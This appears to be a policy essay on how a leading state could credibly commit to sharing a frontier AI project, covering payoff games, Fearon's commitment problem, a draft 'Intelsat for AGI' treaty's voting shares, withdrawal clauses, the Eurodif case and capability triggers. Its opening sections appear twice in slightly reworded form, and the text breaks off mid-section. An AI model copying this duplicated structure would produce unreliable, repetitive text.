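# Commitment devices and phased transfer schedules for sharing a frontier AI project

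## Sharing a frontier AI project, and why the offer may not be believed

A frontier AI project is an effort by a company or government to build one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Few countries host one. Because the strongest system may give its owner a large economic and military advantage, some writers on AI governance want the leading state, meaning the one whose project is ahead, to internationalise that project by moving control of it from one national government to several governments jointly. The leading state would offer to share its project with partner states, which may be allies or rivals.

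The leading state can also take the offer back. It may get a new head of government, change its mind, or find after a few years that it can do without the partners. Partner states know this, so they may turn down even a sincere offer. A commitment device is an arrangement made now that penalizes a later breach, slows it, makes it visible, or limits the damage to the partners. One such device is a phased transfer schedule, under which the leading state hands over access or control in agreed steps, taking each step only after someone has verified the last.

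### What a state can share

A frontier project has four main ingredients, and they differ in how easily a state can give them away and get them back.

The model weights are the numbers that a system learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Copies cost almost nothing to make and nobody can recall them, though they lose value as newer models overtake them. The chips are specialised processors that stay in large data centres, where the host government can seize them or cut their power. The algorithms are the methods and code for training, which someone could carry away on a memory stick. Staff know-how is what nobody wrote down, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a training run going across thousands of chips. A state that receives only the weights can run the current model but may not know how to build the next one.

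A leading state can draw on these ingredients to share access, profits, votes or physical control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, combines all four. It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Access usually means that partners send requests to a model running on someone else's computers, and it can end overnight. In June 2026, a US government order to bar foreign nationals from two models led their developer, Anthropic, to switch them off for every customer, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Partners receive profits through shares or payments, which depend on the leading state's courts and on companies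 continuing to pay. Votes give partners a say over what the project trains and releases, for as long as the people who run the machines carry out the result. Physical control means that a partner itself holds something, such as a copy of the weights, part of a decryption key, a data centre or an off switch.

Physical control takes two forms. Stopping power is a partner's ability to prevent or halt use of the system, and using power is its ability to run the system without the leading state's consent. Forethought wants the leaders of every founding member to have kill switches for the project's data centres, in case the United States takes full control of those centres after creating AGI. A kill switch gives a partner only stopping power. A partner that uses it has no AI afterwards, and the leading state can still run the model if it has copied the weights to a data centre without a switch.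 A partner with its own copy of the weights and its own chips can keep using the model after the partnership breaks down, but it cannot prevent the leading state from using it too.

Sharing the power to use the system gives more parties access to a dangerous technology and creates more places to steal it from. Sharing the power to stop it lets a single nervous or hostile partner shut down a system that all the others depend on.

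### The commitment problem

Schelling (1980), in a reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, notes that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and explains that this right lets a firm make promises others can rely on. A firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow, because lenders would have no hold on it. In Schelling's more famous example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner sincerely promises not to, but the two may find no way to make the promise credible.

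*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes a commitment from a credible commitment. An actor makes a commitment when it binds itself so that going back would be impossible or would leave it much worse off. The commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. A leading state might bind itself thoroughly and still not be believed, because its partners have no way to inspect the arrangements that bind it.

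A small game shows how this affects an offer to share. The partner states move first, and accept or refuse. If they accept, they give something up. Under Forethought's plan, for instance, members stop training frontier models outside the shared project. The leading state then honours the deal or breaks it. The payoffs are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Leading state | Partner states |
|---|---|---|
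| Honoured deal | 6 | 6 |
| Broken deal | 9 | 0 |
| No deal | 4 | 3 |

Both sides prefer an honoured deal to no deal. The leading state gets money, engineers and a secure supply of chips, and the partners get a share in something they could not build alone. Once the partners have contributed, though, the leading state gets 9 by breaking the deal and only 6 by honouring it, so it breaks the deal. The partners foresee this and refuse, because they would get 0 from a broken deal and 3 on their own. The leading state's freedom to cheat therefore leaves it with 4 and the partners with 3, when each could have had 6. Promising not to cheat doesn't help, because a state that planned to cheat would make the same promise.

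In practice the partners would be guessing at the chance of a breach. If they put it at *p*, accepting is worth 6(1 − *p*) to them, which is more than 3 as long as *p* is below one half. So a leading state with a good reputation might get its deal without a commitment device.

A reputation for keeping agreements matters most when the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other. Schelling thought that many agreements hold for this reason, because cheating today would destroy later agreements that are worth more. Suppose the game repeats every year and honouring the deal earns the leading state 6 a year. A breach earns it 9 once, after which nobody will deal with it and it gets 4 a year. If it values next year's payoff at 60 per cent or more of this year's, honouring the deal pays. But if the breach earns 9 every year from then on, because the leading state no longer needs anyone, no amount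 of patience makes honouring the deal worthwhile. Fearon (1995) makes the same point in *Rationalist Explanations for War* with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. They cannot learn to cooperate over repeated meetings, because one who wrongly trusts the other at the first meeting is killed. Much of the disagreement about sharing AI is about which of these cases it resembles, and I don't think anyone can yet say which.

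## Sharing a frontier AI project, and why the offer may not be believed

A frontier AI project is an effort by a company or a government to build one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Few countries host one. Because the strongest system may bring its owner a large economic and military advantage, some writers on AI governance want the state whose project is ahead, the leading state, to internationalise it, which means moving control from one national government to several governments jointly. The states to which the leading state offers a share are the partner states, and they may be allies or rivals.

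The leading state can also take the offer back. It may get a new head of government, change its mind, or find after a few years that it can do without the partners. Partner states know this, so they may turn down a sincere offer. A commitment device is an arrangement made now that penalizes a later breach, slows it, makes it visible or limits the damage to the partners. Staged transfer is one such device. The leading state hands over access or control on an agreed, phased schedule, taking each step only after someone has verified the previous one.

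### What a state can share

A frontier project has four main ingredients, and they differ in how easily a state can give them away and get them back.

The model weights are the numbers that a system learns in training. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model. A copy costs almost nothing to make and nobody can recall it, though it loses value as newer models overtake it. The chips are specialised processors that fill large data centres. They stay where they are, and the host government can seize them or cut their power. The algorithms are the methods and code for training, small enough to take away on a memory stick. Staff know-how is unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a training run going across thousands of chips. A state that receives only the weights can run today's model but may not know how to build the next one.

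A leading state can share access to a frontier AI project, its profits, votes on its decisions, or physical control of it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, combines all four. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Access usually means that partners send requests to a model running on someone else's computers, and it can end overnight. In June 2026, a US government order to bar foreign nationals from two models led their developer, Anthropic, to switch them off for every customer, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Profits reach partners through shares or payments, and partners depend on the leading state's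 courts and companies to keep the money coming. Votes give partners a say over what the project trains and releases, for as long as the people who run the machines carry out the result. Physical control means that a partner itself holds something such as a copy of the weights, part of a decryption key, a data centre or an off switch.

Two forms of physical control are easy to confuse. Stopping power is a partner's ability to prevent or halt use of the system, and using power is its ability to run the system without the leading state's consent. Forethought wants the leaders of every founding member to have kill switches for the project's data centres, in case the United States takes full control of those centres after creating AGI. A kill switch gives a partner only stopping power. A partner that uses it has no AI afterwards, and if the leading state has already copied the weights to a data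 centre without a switch, the partner has not stopped anything either. A partner with its own chips and its own copy of the weights has using power instead. It can keep running the model after the partnership breaks down, but it cannot prevent the leading state from doing the same.

Giving partners the power to use the AI puts a dangerous technology in more hands and gives thieves more places to steal it from, while giving them the power to stop it lets a single nervous or hostile partner shut down something all the others depend on.

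### The commitment problem

Schelling (1980), in a reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, along with the right to sue. Being open to lawsuits lets a firm make promises. A firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow, since lenders could not enforce repayment. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, but even if he means it, the two may find no way to make the oath credible.

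*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes making a commitment from making it credible. An actor makes a commitment when it binds itself so that going back would be impossible or would leave it much worse off. The commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. A leading state might bind itself thoroughly and still not be believed, because its partners have no way to check that it is bound.

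A small game with invented payoffs illustrates how this affects an offer to share. The partner states move first, and accept or refuse. Accepting means giving something up. Under Forethought's plan, for instance, members stop training frontier models outside the shared project. The leading state moves second, and either honours or breaks the deal.

| Outcome | Leading state | Partner states |
|---|---|---|
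| Honoured deal | 6 | 6 |
| Broken deal | 9 | 0 |
| No deal | 4 | 3 |

Both sides prefer an honoured deal to no deal. The leading state gets money, engineers and a secure supply of chips, and the partners get a share in something they could not build alone. Once the partners have contributed, though, the leading state gets 9 by breaking the deal and only 6 by honouring it, so it breaks the deal. The partners expect this and refuse to join, because they would get 0 if the deal were broken and 3 on their own. The leading state then ends up with 4 and the partners with 3, although an honoured deal would have given each side 6. Promising not to cheat doesn't help the leading state, because a state that planned to cheat would make the same promise.

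Real partners would have to guess whether the leading state would breach the deal. If they put the chance of a breach at *p*, accepting is worth 6(1 − *p*) to them, which is more than the 3 they get by refusing as long as *p* is below one half. So a leading state with a good reputation might get its deal without a commitment device.

A good reputation matters most when the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other. Schelling thought that many agreements hold because cheating today would destroy later agreements that are worth more. Suppose the game repeats every year, and a breach earns the leading state 9 once, after which nobody will deal with it and it gets 4 a year. If it values next year's payoff at least 60 per cent as much as this year's, it does at least as well by honouring the deal. But if the breach earns 9 every year from then on, because the leading state no longer needs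 anyone, no amount of patience makes honouring the deal worthwhile. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, makes a related point with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. They cannot learn to cooperate over repeated meetings, because whoever wrongly trusts the other the first time is killed.

### Why a growing lead makes it worse

Fearon's larger question was why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers was the commitment problem: a bargain exists that both sides prefer to war, but at least one of them would have an incentive to renege on it. He applied this to a state whose power is rising. In his game two states divide a good worth 1 in every period. The rising state's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ now and will be *p*₂ from the next period on. It cannot promise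 to forgo the leverage this will bring, so later it will demand as much as the other side will tolerate without fighting. The most it can do for the declining state is to hand over the whole good in the present period. Fearon shows that the declining state will attack at once anyway if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *c* is the declining state's cost of war and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both sides put on the next period relative to this one.

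Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.8, with δ at 0.9 and *c* at 1. The good is then worth 10 in all. Fighting now is worth 4 to the declining state, which is half of 10, minus the cost of 1. Peace is worth at most 1.9 to it, because it could get no more than the whole good this period and a tenth of it in each later one. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each side, and the rising state would sign it today but wouldn't keep to it, even though neither state in Fearon's game lies or changes its aims.

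Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised the result. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, so both the size and the speed of the shift matter. The surplus is what is left of the whole after subtracting what each side could secure by force. If war also costs the rising state 1, the surplus in the example is 2 and the shift, on Powell's measure, is 2.3, so the bargain fails. If the rising state's chance of winning had instead risen only from 0.5 to 0.55, the shift would have been 0.05 and a bargain could have held.

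AI may cause a large, fast shift in power. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, describe a scenario they call speculative, in which a project builds AGI, uses it to reach superintelligence quickly, and becomes able to automate almost the whole economy or disarm other powers without bloodshed. They expect a project's lead over the world to be greater the faster AI progress is, the longer that progress lasts, and the less the project relies on outsiders. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, extends Fearon's argument and claims that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state gains such power. Partner states also have milder options. They can refuse the offer, run their own programmes, or withhold the equipment that chipmakers need.

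The partners' threats have the same weakness as the leading state's promises. Fearon points out that if the declining state could commit itself to fight later, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to fight now. The partners would like to threaten to cut off chip equipment the day the leading state breaks the deal, but the leading state will question whether they would still dare to once it is much stronger.

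### What a device has to change

In the game, a commitment device can make the offer credible by imposing a penalty of more than 3 on the leading state for a breach. Its payoff from a breach then falls from 9 to below the 6 it gets from honouring the deal, so the partners can accept. The penalty might be a lawsuit, lost trade, or data centres that stop working. It has to be likely as well as large. A penalty of 5 with a 50% chance of being imposed lowers the expected payoff from a breach by only 2.5, so the leading state still cheats.

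The other repair is to leave the partners with at least 3 after a breach, for example through a copy of the weights or a national programme that they never closed. They then have nothing to lose by accepting, but the leading state still has a reason to breach, since it prefers 9 to 6. Smaller amounts help too. Partners who would be left with 2 instead of 0 should accept as long as they put the chance of a breach at no more than three quarters. Some devices might both protect the partners and remove the temptation to breach. The partners' copy of the weights would do this if it eroded the leading state's advantage so far that a breach brought it 5 instead of 9, which is less than the 6 it gets by keeping the deal.

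Binding commitments can harm whoever makes them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that commitments made through AI systems can prevent recourse when the stakes are high, and can enable extortion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the United States could promise not to misuse powerful AI, raises the worry that being able to make such promises might help adversaries coerce the country into particular ones. Schelling made a similar point about the secret ballot. A voter who cannot prove how he voted cannot sell his vote, but nobody can bully him into proving it either. *Demonstrating Restraint* also suggests that an agreement among several countries may allow stronger mechanisms than one country could use alone, which is a reason to consider shared projects as well as pledges.

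### Three changes of heart

A change of heart means the leading state wants to withdraw its offer. This can happen in three ways, and a commitment device that works against one may be useless against another.

A successor government may repudiate the deal. Powell lists the fact that one Congress cannot bind another among the reasons bargainers cannot commit to future divisions. A new head of government may also value the deal differently. If the successor thinks an honoured deal is worth 3 to the country, and the predecessor thought it was worth 6, the penalty for a breach has to exceed 6 for the deal to hold.

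The head of government who made the offer may reconsider it after a war scare, a bad election or a leak from a partner's laboratory. Sometimes withdrawing will be the right decision, so a commitment device should not make it impossible. Delay is probably more useful in this case than against a successor who campaigned on leaving.

The lead may also grow until the leading state no longer needs its partners. This is Fearon's rising state, and the problem can arise even if the state's leaders and their views stay the same. Say a device adds 4 to the penalty for a breach. On the day of signing, cheating brings 9 − 4 = 5 and the deal is safe. Once the prize has grown to 12, cheating brings 8 and the deal is no longer safe. The penalty may also shrink as the prize grows, because a state that doesn't need others' trade or goodwill has little to fear from losing them. MacAskill and Hadshar note that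 a project in this position might choose to give power back to others, for example by handing over the weights, but the choice would belong to the project. They think other countries could possibly check its power by threatening to go to war or to withhold essential chipmaking components, if they act while those threats still carry weight.

### Four questions and four positions

An assessment of any proposed commitment device has to answer four questions. Could one official break it, or would a legislature, a court and a foreign government all have to act? What would the leading state lose by breaking it, measured at the time of the breach rather than at signing? How soon would others notice? What would the partners still hold afterwards?

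Partners may find it hard to tell whether a promise has been broken. Schelling observed that the fulfilment of some promises can't be measured, such as a country's promise to stimulate exports "as much as possible", so bargainers may have to write their terms around something they can observe, even if it isn't what they care about. Partners also need to notice a breach within the breakout time, which is the time the leading state needs after a breach to get beyond their power to respond. A bare promise of access does badly on nearly every count. A single order can end it, the leading state may face some bad press and lose some customers, and although the partners notice within minutes, they are left with little beyond what they learned while it lasted.

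There are four positions on what could bind the leading state to its offer. The first relies on law, using treaties, votes, foreign ownership and capability triggers (duties that take effect when AI reaches a stated level) to increase the number of people who must agree to a breach and the penalties for one. The second relies on divided possession, spreading weights, keys, chips and staff so that the leading state cannot run the project alone or the partners can continue without it. Schelling gives a similar example, in which two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. The third relies on pacing, so that little is at risk at any one time. This can be done through staged transfer or through graduated reciprocal steps (GRIT), in which one side announces and makes small concessions without prior agreement, then enlarges them if the other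 responds in kind. The fourth is that nothing can bind the leading state. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) holds that when a state believes its survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs, because the gain from breaking an agreement outweighs any penalty. The paper still argues that states would by default do better to cooperate than to race, because racing makes strategic sense only if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and in that case the risks of conflict and loss of control are also highest.

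## Treaties, voting shares and foreign ownership

The case for binding the leading state by law is that a head of government who wants to withdraw an offer to share AI must first get past lawsuits, legislators and angry investors. Once the offer has become a treaty, voting seats on a board or shares in a company, some people at home and abroad stand to lose from a breach and have ways to fight it.

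Courts can delay a state's withdrawal from a treaty. In 2017 the South African High Court set aside the government's notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, so the country's obligations continued. Investors can also resist a government that breaks its commitments, especially if they are powerful. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) wants political and economic elites in many countries, including the leading state, to hold stock in the company that builds AGI, so that they lose money if a government seizes it. He compares this to multinationals that bring in prominent local business families as co-investors when building expensive infrastructure where the rule of law is weak.

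A breach also has consequences abroad, which seem to affect even strong states. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that many regional powers leave an organisation hoping for something better, then return with little changed because an imperfect organisation proved better than none. This should only partly reassure partner states, because the powers that returned had needed those organisations. Legal commitments therefore seem more likely to restrain a new or wavering head of government than a state whose lead keeps growing.

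### The votes in an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's proposal includes a plain-English draft treaty for a shared project. Its author, William MacAskill, is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, but they are definite enough to test. The nine founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Members contribute money or services and agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the organisation approves.

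Votes are proportional to equity. The United States gets 52%, the eight other founders share 15%, and the treaty reserves 10% for all states in good standing, meaning those that have neither trained large models without permission nor attacked members. Non-founding members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies can also buy shares, but without votes, so the balance of power depends on who buys them.

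| Holder | Equity | Votes if states buy the whole 23% | Votes if companies buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% | 67.5% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 15% | 19.5% |
| States in good standing | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Non-founding buyers | 23% | 23% | 0% |

The United States has 52% of the votes, so it can pass any ordinary decision alone. MacAskill accepts this to make the plan feasible, since he expects American domination without an international project. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. These include amending the treaty, deploying a model, releasing weights, and setting limits on the principles the AI follows, for example to stop it from being loyal to a single country.

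The United States holds 52% of the vote, 14.7 points short of the two-thirds needed to pass a major decision alone. It can block any major decision, because the other members together hold only 48%. Enforcing the treaty is itself a major decision. If the United States seized the project's data centres once it had AGI, and the partners called a vote on enforcement, the motion would fail even if every other member voted for it. A rule that no member may vote on its own breach would solve the voting problem, but somebody would still have to carry out the result.

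The list of major decisions also omits permission for a member to train a large model of its own. Read literally, the draft lets the United States approve its own outside project by simple majority. The United States would have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research, but if it evaded that oversight, the partners would again need a vote on enforcement, which they would lose.

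Sales to companies make the partners' position worse. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could amend the treaty by itself. That seems unlikely, because companies would need to own at least 22 of the 23 points. But the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members and not for non-members in good standing, so the reserved 10% might carry no votes either. In that case, companies would need only 12 points. The drafters could close this gap by requiring two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares.

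Forethought's summary of the plan includes another safeguard that the draft treaty lacks. Major decisions need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) as well as two-thirds of the votes. Without the founders' rule, the United States could win a major vote with the help of newer members and states in good standing, who may hold 33% between them, even if all eight other founders objected. With the rule, it would need five of those founders to agree, however many shares companies had bought, and any four founders could block a decision. A state that is giving up its own AI programme to become a founder would do well to insist on the rule. The rule wouldn't help with enforcement, though, which the United States could block either way.

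So the votes mainly protect partners from having the terms quietly rewritten. As long as the two-thirds rule holds, a leading state that wants different terms has to persuade some of its partners or break the treaty openly, and an open breach is easier to see and punish. MacAskill proposes physical safeguards against an open breach. Besides the kill switches, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights.

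The draft treaty is also temporary. Members have to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat, too, began with a phase that the United States dominated, then gradually gave other countries more power. An AGI project could instead shift power away from the partners. If the talks take place after AGI, the partners will be in the position of Fearon's declining state, negotiating permanent terms with a state much stronger than the one they signed with.

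### Leaving with notice

The draft has no withdrawal clause, which makes it harder to leave lawfully under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 54 allows a state to leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no withdrawal terms, Article 56 allows a state to leave without that consent only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Where withdrawal is allowed, the default notice period is twelve months, according to *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016). The United States has never ratified the Convention, but lawyers widely regard these rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed.

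A leading state that wanted to leave anyway might appeal to Article 62, on a "fundamental change of circumstances". The article applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. A government that cited AGI as the change would struggle to show that the parties to a treaty about building AGI had not foreseen it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests a more plausible case, in which a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have. Huysmans and Crombez note that legal scholars disagree about whether the doctrine is valid and how it applies, so the outcome would be uncertain even then.

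Many treaties allow withdrawal outright. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement (2020)* describes two good reasons for this that earlier scholars had proposed. A state is more willing to join if it knows it can leave when others leave or conditions change. It is also safer as a member if the others must give long notice before leaving. For partner states, the notice period serves as the commitment device.

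Finke's survey of arms-control and environmental treaties shows how much withdrawal notice periods vary. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice and the START nuclear treaty six. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ran for at least about 14 years and required two years' notice. Under the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, a state must give twelve months' notice and remains bound while it is fighting a war. Under the Paris climate agreement, states could not give notice for the first three years and then had to give one year's notice, making four years in total, the length of a US presidential term. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on the day after the 2020 election, and his successor brought the country back 107 days later.

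For a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI, Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a state outside the treaty that was previously far behind, but has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and started to build a data centre. He bases the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site is twelve months. Four months is relatively short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed.

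The right notice period for a shared project would probably be longer. Finke worries that members will be stuck in a treaty while an outsider overtakes them. The partners in a shared project have more to fear from the leading state, so they need enough notice to rebuild what they gave up. Four months would be enough to build one data centre at record speed, if the partners already had the chips and electricity. They would still have to hire researchers and train a model while the leading state trained its next one.

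A notice period also achieves little if the leading state can stop cooperating during it. A state that gives a year's notice and stops sharing new models the same day has effectively already left. The treaty would have to keep access, inspections and votes going until the last day. It could also free the partners from their ban on outside training as soon as the notice arrives. Announcing its exit would then hurt the leading state, since its partners could become competitors again.

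Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, and to disputes over withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A shared project that included every serious contender would meet his condition. But he also thinks that states that keep too little of their sovereignty are more likely to violate an agreement, so a leading state with no lawful way out might break the treaty.

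### Foreign owners instead of member states

International law may not stop the leading state's legislature from breaking a treaty. Bostrom points out that if Congress passes a statute that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts apply the statute, and the foreign parties have no remedy in those courts. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from atomic technology despite wartime agreements that promised full cooperation. Bostrom therefore prefers to rely on property law. In his open global investment model, one or more companies build AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and states all over the world buy their shares. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process and just compensation. An ordinary statute can't remove this protection, which also covers foreign shareholders, and they can sue in American courts.

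In the game from the previous section, a reliable court could make the offer credible by changing what both sides get from a breach. If it made a leading state that broke the deal pay the partners 4, the leading state would get only 5 from the breach and the partners would still have 4. If the order held only half the time, the average payoffs would be 7 for the leading state and 2 for the partners, and the offer would fail again. The offer's credibility therefore depends heavily on how courts behave when the government says that national security is at stake.

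Besides relying on courts, Bostrom borrows devices from oil and mining companies that operate under unstable governments, such as holding some of the company's intellectual property through firms overseas. The company could also keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad, so that a seizure at home would not capture everything. American leaders would pledge at the start, and periodically repeat, that they won't nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Ideally they would put these pledges into laws and treaties. If the United States seized the company anyway, foreign governments could shut its products out of their markets, use any treaty rights they had and, as a last resort, seize the data centres on their soil.

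Voting power would not necessarily follow ownership, so the partners would need to look at the share classes before the percentages. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone in the world can buy class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes and class C shares a thousand, and the company might restrict both to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. The numbers are only examples, but under them an investor with 1% of the shares, all class C, would outvote the other 99% by about ten to one if those were all class A. A foreign state that held 20%, the upper limit he suggests for any one country, might have almost no say.

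The more serious weakness is that the leading state can control the AI's development and restrict access to it without seizing any shares. Under Bostrom's model, the US government could still halt the development of more advanced AI or block the sale of any product, and he expects it might restrict exports of the best AI for military reasons. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models left its shareholders' stakes intact. If a foreign government lost access to the system, investors from that country would still own their shares and might even profit from them.

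Compensation has limits too. Bostrom mentions US laws that have allowed presidents to freeze or seize foreign assets in emergencies, often with judicial review or payment only afterwards. He also recounts how the US Army took the Black Hills in 1876–77, after miners found gold there, although an 1868 treaty had guaranteed the land to the Sioux. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million. They refused it because they want the land, and the fund has grown to around $2 billion. A partner state that joined an AI project for its own security would be in much the same position if its share were seized, because it would have a valid claim to money but would still need the AI.

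Bostrom concedes that rivals such as China might continue their own projects even if they held many shares and trusted the United States to respect their ownership. He argues that shared ownership would still be better than the realistic alternatives, a national project or a privately held company, because it would give rivals less reason to race. He also thinks property rights and a treaty are compatible. Property rights could come first, since companies and corporate law already exist, and a treaty could reinforce them later.

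### Iran's share in a French uranium plant

Iran's experience with Eurodif shows what a share can be worth when another state runs the plant. France and several other countries set up Eurodif in the 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations at a plant in France. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Shah lent France's Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, and the loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output. Iran paid a further $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries. It also owned 40% of Sofidif, a joint company with France that held a quarter of Eurodif, giving Iran an indirect 10% stake.

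Iran was the first to break the arrangement. After the 1979 revolution, the new government, which at first had no interest in nuclear power, cancelled its contract and stopped paying. It wanted its loan back, and French companies wanted compensation. The French courts had to consider whether the companies could seize the loan repayments that France owed Iran, the question in *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others (2021)*. By 1991 the two governments were close to a settlement, and Iran wanted uranium again. French newspapers blamed a last-minute Iranian request for uranium for the collapse of a planned signing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*.

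The settlement came at the end of that year. Arms Control Today reports that Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and its interest. The interest comes to about 2.8% a year if France paid the full sum in 1991. Iran kept its shares, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that the 1991 agreements gave it no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. France maintained that the old supply contract had expired in 1990, and the plant never delivered any fuel to Iran. In 2007 France also blocked a dividend, because the UN Security Council had frozen the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

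This is an imperfect test, because Iran defaulted before it came under sanctions. A supporter of legal commitments could fairly say that the law worked, since France repaid the loan with interest and never confiscated the shares, even though relations between the two countries were often terrible. Yet in 2007 Iran still owned a tenth of the plant and was getting nothing from it. An owner of AGI shares could end up in the same position if the host state respected the shares but refused access to the models.

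Arms Control Today contrasts Eurodif with Urenco, an enrichment company that Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom run under an international agreement. French law alone governed Eurodif, and only France had access to the technology, so the other partners could find it hard to judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in new methods. Foreign governors on the board of an AGI project would have the same trouble voting on whether a model was safe to deploy if they had no engineers inside the project. Iran cites France's refusal as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

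## Obligations triggered by capability milestones

A government that refuses to share its AI project today may still promise to share it once the AI can do something it can't do yet. Such a promise, when written into a treaty or contract, is a capability trigger. For example, the leading state might promise to give its partners equal access as soon as its AI can do the work of the project's human AI researchers.

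States should find such a duty easier to accept than immediate sharing, because the advantage they sign away is distant and uncertain. Suppose sole control of such a system would be worth 10 to the leading state, and its officials see a one in five chance of building it during the life of the treaty. By promising to share it, they give up 2 on average, so partners can secure the promise with money and chips worth 3. Once the system exists, the same promise means giving up 10. Microsoft may have reasoned this way when it invested in OpenAI in 2019. The terms allowed OpenAI's board to cut off Microsoft's access if the board decided that AI could outsmart humans. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision at the time.

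A trigger also makes it harder for a new head of government to back out. If a treaty makes the duty to share take effect automatically, a successor has to break the treaty to keep the AI, whereas if the leading state has only said that it hopes to share, the successor can simply never make the offer.

But the state that gave up 2 on average by signing still has 10 to gain by reneging once it has the system. A trigger therefore helps more with getting states to sign than with getting them to comply.

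### What a trigger has to specify

Drafters have to settle what to measure, where to set the threshold, who certifies that the AI has crossed it, whether the obligation then takes effect automatically or only after a vote, and what happens if the certifiers disagree. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought answers only some of these questions about AGI. An expert committee decides "if necessary" when AI has crossed the threshold, which starts the five-year countdown to permanent terms. The draft doesn't specify who appoints the committee, how it votes or what happens if it splits. Appointments are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could presumably choose the members alone. The fallback deadline of 2045 is more dependable because nobody has to certify it.

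The draft also sets the line very high. It defines AGI as covering essentially all economically useful work, which MacAskill admits is a much higher bar than some people use. A system could do most AI research well before it met that definition, and the leading state could use it to extend its lead until the partners had no way to enforce their claim. Elsewhere, the draft uses an earlier line, barring members from training models outside the project that can "meaningfully automate AI R&D". Partners would be safer if that line also triggered sharing, but the leading state would be less willing to sign because it would be giving up an advantage it expected to have soon.

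If the duty depends on a vote that the leading state can block, as it can block enforcement in the draft treaty, reaching the milestone only starts a discussion. An automatic duty avoids this problem but makes accurate measurement far more important.

### Compute, test scores and expert judgement

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest measure to check. A developer can estimate it in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. MacAskill's draft uses it to limit outside projects to 10²⁷ operations. The Washington Naval Treaty similarly limited the displacement of warships and the diameter of their guns.

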